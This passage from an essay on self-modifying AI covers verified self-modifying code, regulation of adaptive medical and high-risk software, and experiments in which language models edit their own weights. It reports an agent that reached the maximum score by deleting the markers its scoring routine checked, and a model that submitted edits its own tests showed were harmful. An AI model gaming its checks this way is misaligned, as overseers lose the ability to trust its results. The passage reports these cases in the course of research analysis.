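A program that can write new code needs a stronger invariant, one that also restricts what each version can write. If the invariant were only "this version deletes nothing", a version could satisfy it and still write a successor that deletes something. For example, the stronger invariant could be that every instruction in the table comes from an approved list without "delete" on it, and that no approved instruction can change the list.

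Most methods for proving programs correct used to assume that a program's code stays the same while it runs. Shao, Cai and Vaynberg (2007), in *Certified self-modifying code*, dropped this assumption by treating code as ordinary data in memory, so that a proof can specify which instructions an address holds at a given moment. Suppose a program adds 1 to a counter on every pass but sometimes changes that instruction to "add 2", or changes it back. A proof that relied on "add 1" would fail at the first change. But one can prove that the address always holds either "add 1" or "add 2", so the counter never goes down, at least until it reaches the largest number it can store.

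For larger programs, one has to be able to prove things about one part without examining all the others. The usual tool for this is the frame rule:

$$\text{if } \{P\}\, C\, \{Q\}, \text{ then } \{P * R\}\, C\, \{Q * R\}.$$

Here $P$ describes some memory before the code $C$ runs, $Q$ describes it afterwards, and $R$ describes an area that $C$ does not touch. The star means that the two areas do not overlap. Shao and colleagues showed how to use such rules when the memory also contains code that may change. $R$ could then describe a routine that blocks deletions. If we prove that $C$ cannot write to that area, the routine will still be there after $C$ has rewritten everything else. This makes precise the protection that Samuel and Lenat arranged by hand. Shao and colleagues checked their framework with Coq, a program that verifies each step of a proof, and applied it to examples such as a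 boot loader, which copies an operating system into memory and starts it.

In *Verified Just-In-Time Compiler on x86*, Myreen proved that a compiler that writes machine code while a program is running is correct. One version writes all the code at once, and the other writes each piece when the program needs it. His model of the processor includes the instruction cache, a small, fast store of recent instructions. A processor can keep executing an old instruction from the cache after the program has replaced it in memory, so a compiler proved correct without modeling the cache could still fail on a real machine.

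These proofs are good evidence that self-modifying programs are not inherently unpredictable. But they work partly because engineers can specify exactly what the new code should do. A compiler must produce machine code with the same meaning as the original program, whereas nobody has an equally exact definition of which letters an owner would want to see. In a learning agent, invariants are therefore most useful for setting limits, such as which files and tools the agent can reach. If every deletion must go through one small routine, engineers can prove that the routine works as specified and that the agent can't change or bypass it, without explaining billions of weights.

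### Predicting the win without the moves

We can make some useful predictions about a program without proving anything about its code. A beginner playing chess against Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could have been almost certain of losing without being able to predict its moves.

*Vingean uncertainty*, an online reference entry, traces this idea to Vernor Vinge's attempt to write a story about the first person with artificially amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Yudkowsky applied the idea to AI. Anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play chess as well as it does by making them.

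The entry compares Deep Blue with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. Suppose a beginner sees 20 legal moves and gives each a 5 percent chance of being Deep Blue's choice. RandomBlue picks its move at random with those same chances. The beginner's forecast of the next move is the same for both opponents, yet the beginner should expect to lose to Deep Blue and have a good chance against RandomBlue. A surprising move by Deep Blue probably means it found something the beginner missed, while a surprising move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder. Forecasting the same moves but different results would be inconsistent for someone who could work through every line of play, but no real person can do that.

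The rule that one cannot predict a stronger player's moves has exceptions. Someone with Deep Blue's code and an equally fast computer could predict its moves by running it, although the prediction would rely on the machine's skill. In a game as simple as noughts and crosses, people already know the best moves, so even a perfect player cannot surprise them. This second exception, which *Vingean uncertainty* acknowledges, gives designers a reason to keep an agent's task narrow when they can.

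Predicting a program's results from its goal also requires knowing the goal, and knowing that the goal will stay the same and the program will stay competent. Deep Blue met these conditions, but a self-modifying program may not. If a program can rewrite its goal or its evaluator, a prediction based on the present goal may no longer hold after the next rewrite. Rewrites can also make a program less competent. On SWE-bench, nearly half of the new agents that the Darwin Gödel Machine produced could no longer edit code, so a prediction that each rewrite would be at least as capable would often have been wrong.

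A more serious difficulty arises when the program stays competent and keeps its goal. Any legal way of winning is acceptable in chess, but elsewhere people usually care how a program gets its result. When Zhang and colleagues tried to stop their agents from inventing test results, they could reasonably have predicted that some agent would reach the maximum score of 2. One did, by deleting the markers that the scoring routine looked for. Correctly predicting the score would not have warned them that the agent would get it in this harmful way.

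### Rules for software that changes after approval

Regulators have to make decisions about software that changes, even though they cannot examine every later version. Their main solution in the United States and the European Union is to have the manufacturer specify the changes beforehand.

In the United States, the manufacturer of a medical device generally needs a new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it makes a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. A law of December 2022 added an exception for changes that follow a plan the agency has already authorised. The current guidance on such plans for AI is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A plan has three parts:

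- a description of the intended changes
- the methods for developing, testing and introducing them
- an assessment of their benefits and risks

For example, a plan for a device that looks for fractures in X-rays might allow retraining on new images from the same types of scanner, as long as each new version finds at least 95 percent of the fractures in a set of test images. The manufacturer could then release every version that passes without asking the FDA again. It could not use the plan to make the device detect tumours, because changes must stay within the device's intended use. The FDA recommends that a plan contain only a few specific changes, with pass marks set in advance, and that the test data generally come from different sites than the training data.

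The guidance also covers devices that update themselves automatically. The FDA considers these more complex and suggests that manufacturers limit the range of automatic updates. If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the agency may seize the device or go to court. Changing the plan generally requires a new authorisation. This largely rules out unsupervised recursion, since a device may update itself only within a plan that it isn't allowed to change.

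Few manufacturers have used such plans for AI so far. Carvalho and colleagues (2025) found that only 15 of the 1,016 AI-enabled devices the FDA had approved by the end of 2024 had one. The number was probably low partly because the option was still new.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has similar rules for AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that filters job applications. Under Article 43, a provider must have a high-risk system assessed again after a "substantial modification". According to Recital 128, an explanatory passage in the same law, changes that a system makes as it continues to learn do not count if the provider determined them in advance and they were part of the original assessment.

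Article 15 requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. A hiring program that learns from which applicants succeed in the job has this problem. It gets no data on how the people it rejected would have done, so it can keep rejecting good applicants without any evidence of the mistake. The company could interview a random sample of rejected applicants, much as the mail sorter could send some suspected junk to the inbox.

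The phrase "as far as possible" does not specify how much of this would be enough. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also finds legal challenges and shortcomings in the Act's robustness provisions. The Act relies partly on monitoring after release, which Recital 155 describes as key to dealing with risks from systems that continue to learn.

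Most of this does not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, also revises the definition of a safety component because the old one risked classing too many systems as high-risk.

Both sets of rules resemble an invariant because they limit all later versions at once, but the evidence is weaker because it comes mostly from tests of particular versions. The rules also work best when somebody can list the useful changes in advance. That is easy for retraining a fracture detector, but an agent that writes its own tools may make changes nobody thought of, which is part of the reason to use one.

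The FDA has begun to consider this problem in medical devices that use generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. It issued a discussion paper on these devices in August (FDA, 2026). Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that they can change through their prompts and guardrails as well as their models, and that testing every possible input is impractical. The agency is therefore considering assessing them more as doctors are trained, first testing their knowledge and safe behaviour, then gathering evidence from real or realistic clinical conditions. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency may also accept more uncertainty before approval in return for more monitoring later. These are ideas for discussion and do not change any rules.

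### The case for freezing a program

The simplest way to make a self-modifying program predictable is to stop it from modifying itself, so that the version in use is the one somebody tested. The program then cannot lose old abilities or escape a constraint by rewriting itself. When it makes a mistake, an engineer can run the same version on the same input to look for the cause. These are strong reasons to prevent self-modification in a device that could kill someone.

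Freezing a program has to include everything that affects its behaviour. The agents that Zhao and colleagues studied became less safe because their notes changed, even though their models' weights stayed the same. A company that builds on another firm's model may be unable to freeze it if that firm can replace the model at any time.

The main drawback is that a frozen program stops learning while the world keeps changing. In its 2024 guidance, reproduced in Innolitics' *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024), the FDA described learning from real-world data as among the greatest potential benefits of AI. A frozen mail sorter's behaviour is stable, but it will miss more junk each month as senders learn to avoid its rules.

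A compromise is to freeze the program in use, let a copy learn separately, and replace the old version with the copy only at intervals, after testing. The best interval depends on how fast the world changes and how often a bad update gets through the tests. For example, a sorter might misfile 2 percent of letters just after an update, with that rate rising by 0.2 percentage points a week, while each update has a 1 percent chance of containing a serious fault that the tests miss.

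| Updates | Average share of letters misfiled | Chance of at least one serious fault in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 7.2% | 1% |
| Every four weeks | 2.4% | 12% |
| Every week | 2.1% | 41% |

In this example, updating every four weeks instead of yearly removes most of the avoidable errors. Updating weekly prevents only 3 more errors per 1,000 letters and more than triples the chance of a serious fault. The owner of a mail sorter might accept either schedule, since a letter in the wrong folder is easy to move back. If a fault could permanently delete letters, even yearly updates might be too risky without a separate guard against deletion.

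## How capable must a system be before its rewrites help it?

Freezing a program does little harm if most of its rewrites would have made it worse, and how often that happens depends partly on how capable the program is. Several people have argued, starting before any program could test the idea, that a system must reach some threshold of capability before its attempts to improve itself succeed. Below that threshold, they argue, the attempts stop producing gains or make the system worse.

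### Critical size

In lectures in the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether a machine could build another as complicated as itself. Animals have offspring as complicated as themselves, despite a simple reason to expect otherwise. A builder needs both instructions for its product and equipment to carry them out, so it should be more complicated than the product, and each generation should be simpler than the last.

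Von Neumann designed a machine, $M$, that could do the same. It contains a constructor that builds whatever a description specifies, a copier that duplicates descriptions, and a controller that runs the two in turn. If $\varphi(X)$ is the description of $X$, then

$$M + \varphi(M) \;\text{ builds }\; M + \varphi(M),$$
$$M + \varphi(M + D) \;\text{ builds }\; M + D + \varphi(M + D).$$

In the first line, the constructor reads the description to build a new machine, and the copier duplicates the description without interpreting it, so the description never has to contain a description of itself. In the second line, someone has added the plan for an extra device, $D$, so the offspring is more complicated than its parent. Von Neumann concluded that machines below a critical size can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build machines as complicated as themselves or more so. He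 admitted that he had no exact measure of complexity.

This threshold is too low to establish how capable a system must be before its rewrites help it. A short program can print its own code, so almost any general-purpose programming language allows this kind of reproduction. The design also does not explain how to obtain a useful $D$, which is the hard part of self-improvement.

Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence describes a more relevant threshold. He compared a mind to an atomic pile, an early kind of nuclear reactor. A neutron entering a small pile causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a pile above the critical size the disturbance keeps growing. Turing suggested that most human minds are below the critical size, because an idea put to them produces on average less than one idea in reply. He suggested that a few are above it, and asked whether a machine could be too.

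Suppose that each idea leads on average to $k$ more. One idea then produces a total of

$$1 + k + k^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-k} \quad \text{if } k < 1.$$

The total is 2 ideas when $k$ is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. When $k$ is 1 or more, the total has no limit. A machine's $k could therefore rise slowly and steadily while the total grew sharply near 1. If $k$ is instead the size of each gain relative to the one before, a program with a $k$ below 1 stalls, like the coding agent whose gains halved every round. Turing offered the comparison as a suggestion and had no measurements of $k$ for people or machines.

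### Enough knowledge to learn more

After EURISKO, Lenat came to believe that his programs had known too little. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987, with a longer version in 1991), he and Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist, argued that a program must know a great deal about its world to do a complex task well. In unexpected situations, it must also be able to fall back on more general knowledge or draw analogies with distant subjects.

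They expected learning to speed up once a program knew enough, because people mostly learn things that are close to what they already know. A mail program that knows what invoices and plumbers are can learn something from the sentence "the plumber always invoices late", while a program that knows neither can only store the words. Lenat's project Cyc was to cross the threshold in stages. People would enter common-sense knowledge by hand until the program could learn faster by reading, and once it reached the limits of human knowledge, it would learn from its own research.

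Lenat and Feigenbaum expected reading to overtake hand entry in the mid-1990s. It did not, and Cyc's staff kept writing entries by hand long afterwards. Their estimate was wrong, but that doesn't rule out a threshold, since one can always say that it lies higher. The success of language models counts more directly against the plan, because they have since acquired broad knowledge by training on text without a hand-built foundation.

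Brian Cantwell Smith, a computer scientist and philosopher, objected in *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia* (1991) that Lenat and Feigenbaum went straight from broad claims about knowledge to the details of a database, with very little theory about what it takes to know something and use it. An encyclopedia holds many facts but needs a reader who can connect them to the world. If Smith is right, the number of facts in a system is a poor measure of whether it can improve itself, because improvement depends on whether the system can use them.

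### The same improver with different models

The Self-Taught Optimizer, which Eric Zelikman and colleagues presented in 2023, was an early test with language models. It starts with a short program called the improver. Given a piece of code and a way to score it, the improver asks a language model for several better versions and returns the one with the highest score. The improver is itself a piece of code, so it can also work on itself:

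$$I_t = I_{t-1}(\tilde u,\, I_{t-1},\, L),$$

where $I_t$ is the improver after round $t$ and $L$ is the language model, which never changes. The score $\tilde u$ is the average quality of the code an improver produces on a set of other tasks.

With GPT-4 as the language model, the improver's average results on new examples of a test problem rose from round to round. GPT-4 came up with known search methods, such as keeping several promising drafts and combining parts of them. With the weaker GPT-3.5, the average results fell, even though the initial improver was the same. Two models are too few to tell whether self-modification starts to help suddenly as models become more capable.

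Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues describe a similar result from Xue and Yang (2026), who let a model design its own improvement process as it ran. With a strong model, this did better than two kinds of process designed by people, but with a medium model it did worse. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues say their theory predicts this pattern, since a rewritten scaffold can help only as far as the frozen model allows. That limit would explain why the medium model gained less, but not why it did worse with its own process than with one designed by people, because the limit applies to both. A simpler explanation is that the medium model designed a bad process.

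### A strong model edits a weak one

In these experiments the model's weights stayed fixed. On 2 November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT published *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, a blog post in which GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, edited the weights of other networks directly. One of these was Qwen3.5-0.8B, a language model with about 0.8 billion weights that often repeated itself until it reached its limit of 32,768 tokens. Astra could read the weights, change them with code, and run the small model 50 times, but could not train it. *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the small model's accuracy on 500 mathematics problems rose from 7.9 to 48.1 percent after Astra changed about 0.016 percent of its weights.

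The gain is real, but most of it probably came from letting the model finish answers it could already work out. Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, tested the edited model independently and found that it finished and correctly answered 52.1 percent of the problems. The unedited model already scored 41.0 percent with its long reasoning switched off. Syed also used ordinary training to change just 140 weights, which took a few minutes and raised accuracy from about 15 to 39 percent with a limit of 4,096 tokens.

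The results of such editing also depend on luck and on how much room there is for improvement. Hu and colleagues had Astra edit Qwen3.5-0.8B for mathematics in three separate runs, which raised its score on new problems by 29.5, 5.0 and 27.3 points. Qwen3.5-9B already solved 97.7 percent of the same problems. Astra's best candidate edit made that model slightly worse, so Astra kept the original weights. It did the same in 6 of 16 runs overall, which covered different subjects and both models.

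The editor's tools matter as well. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) reports that in the MIT experiments, Astra had to say which of two small models had been trained to flatter its users. It failed in all four attempts when it could see only the weights. When it could also observe how the models processed prompts it wrote, it answered correctly for all three pairs it examined. Its ability had not changed between the two tests, so a threshold measured with one set of tools may not hold with another.

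### Four sizes of one model

The most direct evidence for a threshold comes from Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*. They asked four models of the Qwen3.5 family, with 2, 4, 9 and 27 billion weights, to improve at competition mathematics by editing themselves. Each model could write Python code to read and change its weights. It could also run itself up to 20 times, to inspect its internal states or to compare the edited and original versions on the same practice problems. The software blocked all training.

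At the start, all four models ran out of tokens before finishing many of their answers, but nearly all the answers they finished were correct.

| Session | What the model did | Accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| 2B | Made no edit | Unchanged |
| 4B | Withdrew edits that had scored zero in its tests | Unchanged |
| 9B | Submitted its edit | 47.5% to 0.0% |
| 27B, same token limit as above | Withdrew its edit | Unchanged |
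| 27B, lower token limit during the session | Submitted its edit | 57.2% to 58.3% |
| 27B, lower limit and an outside check (best of eight sessions) | Submitted its edit | 57.2% to 63.8% |

The 2B model could barely use the tools. Nine in ten pieces of code it wrote failed, and at one point it wrote that it was a text model with no weights to edit. The 4B model ran 17 tests, and in every one the original version solved 40 to 50 percent of the problems while the edited version solved none. The model still kept adding edits until it had changed 240 blocks of weights, and it withdrew them only at the end.

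The 9B model ran 18 tests, all on problems it already got wrong, so no test could reveal a loss of accuracy. It concluded that its changes had either made things worse or done nothing, but submitted them anyway. The resulting model wrote garbled text until it ran out of tokens.

The 27B model compared its internal states in 20 finished and 20 unfinished answers. After several edits failed their tests, it slightly weakened the difference between the two sets of states in an early layer. This edit did better in all three of the model's own tests, and the model submitted it. On 490 new problems, with eight answers to each, the edit produced a small but statistically significant gain of 1.1 points. Fan and colleagues conclude that a larger model mainly adds the experiment around the edit. This fits Smith's objection to counting facts, since the 4B model had all the evidence it needed to drop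 its edits early but did not use it.

Only the first four rows of the table compare the models' edits to themselves under the same conditions, and none of those sessions produced an improvement. The 27B model improved only when its answers during the session were limited to 4,096 tokens instead of 16,384, which left time for three times as many tests. The smaller models were not run with the shorter limit. Larger models also did not always harm themselves less. The 2B model was too weak to damage itself, but the 9B model did damage because it could rewrite itself without being able to recognise a bad rewrite.

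A second experiment makes a fairer comparison. In a copy of each model, the researchers overwrote eight rows of one weight matrix with noise, which reduced the copy's accuracy to zero. They then had the undamaged model try to repair the copy, under the same limits at every size. The 27B model found that one matrix contained a weight 1,397 times the matrix's typical value. It capped the extreme values there and in 19 other matrices, which raised the copy's accuracy to 33.0 percent, compared with 58.5 percent for the undamaged model. Capping the damaged matrix alone would have raised it to 55.0 percent, so capping the others did some harm. None of the smaller models restored any accuracy. The 9B model's code at one point printed figures showing that the damaged matrix varied about eight times as much as any other, but the model wrote nothing about this.

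### What the outside check added

In the final set of eight sessions, the 27B model had to have its edit tested before submitting it. The researchers' software ran the edit on 256 hidden practice problems and reported the result to the model, which then decided whether to submit. The model could also compare several edits at once, so the test was not the only change.

The model withdrew in five of the eight sessions, twice after seeing the outside result. The three edits it submitted gained 0.5, 4.0 and 6.6 points on new problems, and the smallest gain could be luck. If withdrawn sessions count as zero, the average gain was about 1.4 points, which describes a typical session better than the best session's 6.6.

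Fan and colleagues write that the accuracy of the model in use only rises over these eight sessions, but the gains did not build on each other, so this is self-modification without recursion. Every session started from the original weights, and each submitted edit replaced the previous one. The three edits came in order from worst to best. Since the sessions differed only in their random seed, any order was equally likely, and this one had a one in six chance.

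The study covers one model family and one subject, and each smaller model completed only one session per task. It is dated 19 November 2026, so other researchers have had little time to repeat it.

### A much smaller model improves itself

Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-WSP*, obtained large gains with a model less than half the size of Fan's smallest. They used Qwen3.5-0.8B, the model that Astra had edited, but had it edit itself. The model filled in a form, rather than writing code, to specify which block of weights to change and how. A fixed program then tested each valid edit on two sets of practice problems and kept it only if the model solved more problems overall and did no worse on either set.

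The best model the researchers found raised its score from 11.8 to 62.2 percent on a set of school mathematics problems. Six runs that they had picked in advance gained an average of 24.7 points. On a harder set, six such runs gained an average of 7.7 points.

The model showed little sign of understanding its edits. Of its 11,580 proposals, 69 percent were invalid, and the program kept only 12 percent of the valid ones. The model's full explanation for one accepted edit was "The cost of one chair is $11," which it had copied from an answer to a practice problem. When the researchers used random edits instead of the model's, the best result on the easier problems was 32.8 percent, compared with 31.9 percent for the model under the same conditions. On the harder problems, the model did better than random editing with the same number of attempts.

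The threshold for useful rewriting therefore depends on the check as well as on the model. Suppose that a share $q$ of a system's proposed edits would help by $g$ points and the rest would do $h$ points of harm. If the check passes a share $a$ of the good edits and $b$ of the bad ones, the expected change per proposal is

$$q\,a\,g - (1-q)\,b\,h.$$

If good edits help as much as bad ones hurt and the system keeps every edit, more than half of its proposals must be good for it to improve on average. If a check passes 80 percent of good edits and 1 percent of bad ones, just over 1 percent of proposals need to be good. But if the system runs tests and ignores the results, good and bad edits pass at the same rate and the threshold returns to one half. The 9B model ignored its test results, while a fixed program applied them for the 0.8B model.

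A good check may not be enough for every model to improve itself. Ling and colleagues point out that their model had an unusually easy fault to repair. It failed to finish about 90 percent of its answers, so almost any edit that stopped it repeating itself would raise the score. They note that Astra, a far stronger editor, could not improve Gemma 3 270M, a small model that rarely repeats itself. When a fault is harder to repair, $q$ may be so small that most of the edits that pass even a good check are bad.

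### A threshold or a slope?

Fan's results would look much the same whether the ability appeared suddenly between 9 and 27 billion weights or grew gradually. Only two of the eight sessions with the outside check produced a clear gain. A smaller model with the same one-in-four chance of success would fail in a single session three times out of four. The smaller models repeatedly ignored or misdesigned their own tests, which is better evidence of a real difference than their failure alone.

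An all-or-nothing result can also hide gradual progress. Suppose a useful rewrite needs six steps, such as writing code that runs, testing the edit and acting on the results. If a model has a 60 percent chance of getting each step right, it completes all six about 5 percent of the time. At 80 percent per step the figure is 26 percent, and at 95 percent it is 74 percent. Fan and colleagues counted how many of six such steps each model reached when editing itself. The 2B model reached none, the 4B three and the 9B four, while the 27B reached five in one session and all six in the next. These counts seem to rise much more gradually with model size than the accuracy figures do.

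A broader test also suggests that success rises gradually, though unevenly, with capability. Von Csefalvay, Doma and colleagues (2026), in *IWIBench*, had ten configurations of language models edit another model's weights in ten kinds of task, such as making it treat the word "saffron" as meaning a cube. Overall scores ranged from 0.01 to 0.46, with several in between. Within single tasks, results were often nearly all or nothing, and no editor made the model give structured answers by default. Averaging over tasks smooths out these jumps, so whether a threshold appears depends partly on how many tasks are combined.

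The scoring can also hide harm, because Von Csefalvay and colleagues counted any loss on a task as zero. The lowest-ranked editor, GLM 5.3, reduced the number of correct target answers from 104 to 85 out of 551 but still received a slightly positive score. Losses like these are the most important data for finding how capable a system must be before its rewrites stop doing damage.

The evidence supports a practical threshold for each combination of model, tools, check and fault, but not a general minimum size. None of it shows that a model has reached the critical size Turing described, where each improvement leads to at least as much further improvement. In Fan's sessions, the model that did the editing never received its own edits. Ling and colleagues let the edited model propose the next edit and compared it with an editor that kept its original weights. On average, the two did about equally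 well, so getting better at mathematics had not made the model better at improving itself. When the best models continued editing themselves, typical runs made little further progress, and one run's score on the harder problems fell from 28.4 to 23.4 percent.

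## How much heuristic capacity earns the name artificial intelligence?

A program can be too weak to improve itself and still count as artificial intelligence (AI). The smallest model that Fan and colleagues tested could barely use the tools for editing its own weights, but it is a language model that can hold a conversation, and most people would call it AI. The threshold for calling a program AI is therefore separate from the threshold for self-improvement, and it depends on what one measures.

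### What "how much" could mean

The simplest measure is the number of rules, but it depends heavily on who is counting, because anyone can join two rules into one with "or". AM's 250 or so heuristics, for example, came to only about 150 pieces of code.

Stored bits are easier to count, but they measure storage rather than skill. A table of the products of all pairs of ten-digit numbers would have nearly $10^{20}$ entries, while the method children learn at school fits on a page and gives the same answers. Similarly, the VC dimension measures how freely a system could label examples, but not whether it labels them well.

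One can instead measure the range of tasks a system can do, or how quickly it learns new ones. A high score on one of these measures, or on skill, doesn't guarantee a high score on the others. A chess engine may beat every living person at chess but be unable to play any other game, while a child who loses every game of chess can learn a dozen other games in a month.

### Block's lookup table

The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that a table of answers would not be intelligent, however large it was, which would mean that quantity alone is not enough for intelligence. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, had mentioned the idea of such a table in 1956, but Block worked it out in detail.

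Block started from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. Suppose a very large team lists all those in which one side always replies sensibly, perhaps as Block's Aunt Bertha would. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge replies, the machine does the same with the conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on.

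The machine would pass any one-hour test, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers had come up with every reply. He compared it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's games are brilliant, but they aren't evidence that he can play chess.

Block thought that if programmers gave a machine general ways of learning and solving problems, the resulting intelligence would be the machine's own, not theirs. By this standard, Samuel's checkers player deserves more credit for its weights, which it worked out from its games, than for its 38 terms, which Samuel supplied.

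The usual reply is that nobody could build such a table. Block considered a rough estimate of $10^{15}$ meaningful 20-word sentences, with 100 sentences in an hour's conversation, which gives a list of $10^{1500}$ entries. A smaller table stores only one reply to each thing the judge might type, but if the judge types 50 sentences, there are still $10^{750}$ possible paths. The observable universe contains roughly $10^{80}$ atoms, so even at one atom per entry, the atoms would run out at the judge's sixth sentence. The blog post *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) introduces a paper that answers Block and concludes, in its title, that "There can be no Turing-Test–passing memorizing machines".

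Block replied that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a definition. If intelligence were simply the capacity to reply sensibly, even an imaginary machine with this capacity would be intelligent. He also suggested ways to shrink the table, such as limiting the test to the 850 words of Basic English or imitating someone who doesn't listen carefully. He admitted that these only postpone the explosion in size.

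Block's reply protects his point about the definition, but the size of the table still matters for judging real machines. No machine that fits in the universe could sustain a long conversation by lookup alone, so a program that converses well for that long must be doing something else. Good conversation can therefore be strong evidence of intelligence without being the same thing as intelligence. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply, disputes even Block's point about the definition, arguing that Block's machine lacks intelligence because of how it uses language rather than how it works inside.

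### Heuristics that keep a search small

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two more founders of AI, saw intelligence as the ability to solve problems without such a table. In their 1975 lecture *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, they argued that intelligent systems search among possible solutions and use what they know to keep the search small. Block quotes their claim that intelligence has to "avert the ever-present threat of the exponential explosion of search".

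A chess player often has about 30 legal moves, so a program that looks six moves ahead has to consider $30^6$, or 729 million, lines of play. If its heuristics narrow each choice to three moves, it has to consider only $3^6$, or 729, which is a million times fewer. This suggests that how much search the heuristics save without making the results worse is a better measure of heuristic capacity than the number of rules. But this measure works only for problems that can be described as a search, and no particular saving marks the point where AI begins.

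Block considered adding this condition to the definition, so that a system would have to both reply sensibly and avert the explosion. He pointed out that anyone who adds it already accepts his main claim that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its answers. He also found the condition ambiguous. If a system only has to postpone the explosion, a table with enough memory-saving tricks might qualify for a short test. People might not meet a requirement to avoid the explosion altogether, because human thinking may work only on problems that are short enough.

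Block's other counterexample is a computer that works out what a person would type by calculating the motion of every particle in the person's body. The calculation need not involve an exponential search, but Block thought the computer would only be imitating a thinker. His conclusion seems less clear here than it does for the table, because the calculation would have to reproduce every step in the person's brain.

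### Goals and environments

In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), McCarthy defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", which leaves the method open. He added that people, many animals and some machines have it in different kinds and degrees, but admitted that nobody could yet characterise in general which kinds of computation to call intelligent. His definition excludes very little, since even a thermostat achieves a goal. In a 1979 essay, he was willing to say that a thermostat believes the room is too hot or too cold.

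*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) turns a similar idea into a formula. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter compared many definitions of human intelligence by psychologists and concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In symbols:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi.$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, meaning anything that chooses its next action from its history of actions, observations and rewards, and $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is its universal intelligence.
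- $\mu$ is an environment, such as a game, which sends the agent observations and rewards.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment $\mu$.
- $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum.

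Simple environments count for more because Legg and Hutter consider it intelligent to prefer simple explanations, a principle known as Occam's razor. An intelligence test might ask what follows 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 3, 5 and 20 bits. A specialist earns a reward of 1 in the most complex and 0.1 in each of the others. A simple learner earns only 0.1 in the most complex but 0.6 in each of the others. The specialist scores about 0.016 and the learner about 0.094. Legg and Hutter rank the chess computer Deep Blue below a very basic learning program for the same reason. That program only keeps a table of how much reward followed each action and usually repeats the best one, but it can do this in almost any environment, while Deep Blue can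 only play chess.

Nobody can calculate an agent's true score, because no program can compute $K$ for every environment. Legg and Veness tried to approximate the score in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), and acknowledged that building a practical test from it is not straightforward. $K$ also depends on the language used to write the shortest program. Legg and Hutter point out that changing the language changes $K$ by at most a fixed number of bits, which is small for reasonable choices. But a change of 20 bits alters an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

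*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the focus on decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Block's argument raises a further problem. The formula considers only what an agent does, so a lookup table that always chose the same actions as an intelligent agent would get the same score.

### Learning as the test

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet objected that developers can produce skill at a fixed task with enough built-in knowledge or training data. He therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how unfamiliar the tasks were. If two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at a new card game, one after 20 games and the other after 2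 million, the first is more intelligent by this definition. Block's table would score zero because it never acquires a skill.

Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, defined intelligence in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019) as the capacity to adapt to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. He reasoned that a program with all the knowledge and time it needs can just follow a procedure. A system needs intelligence when it faces something unforeseen and can't examine every possibility before acting.

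Wang's definition would exclude Block's table, because the table already contains every answer it will need. It would also exclude AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's formula, because AIXI needs unlimited computing power. Wang's definition is arguably closer to what people admire in a clever person, who often has to act quickly on very little information. However, it would also exclude many programs that people have called AI for decades.

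### What the law counts as AI

Lawmakers need a definition that courts can apply to particular products. In 2023, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, revised its definition of an AI system to a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. The OECD adds that AI systems vary in how autonomous they are and how much they adapt after deployment.

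The EU's AI Act uses nearly the same words and adds that a system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explains that the word "may" allows a system to count as AI even if it learns nothing after its release. But the system must be able to infer, and the Act's recitals exclude systems that only carry out rules defined by people.

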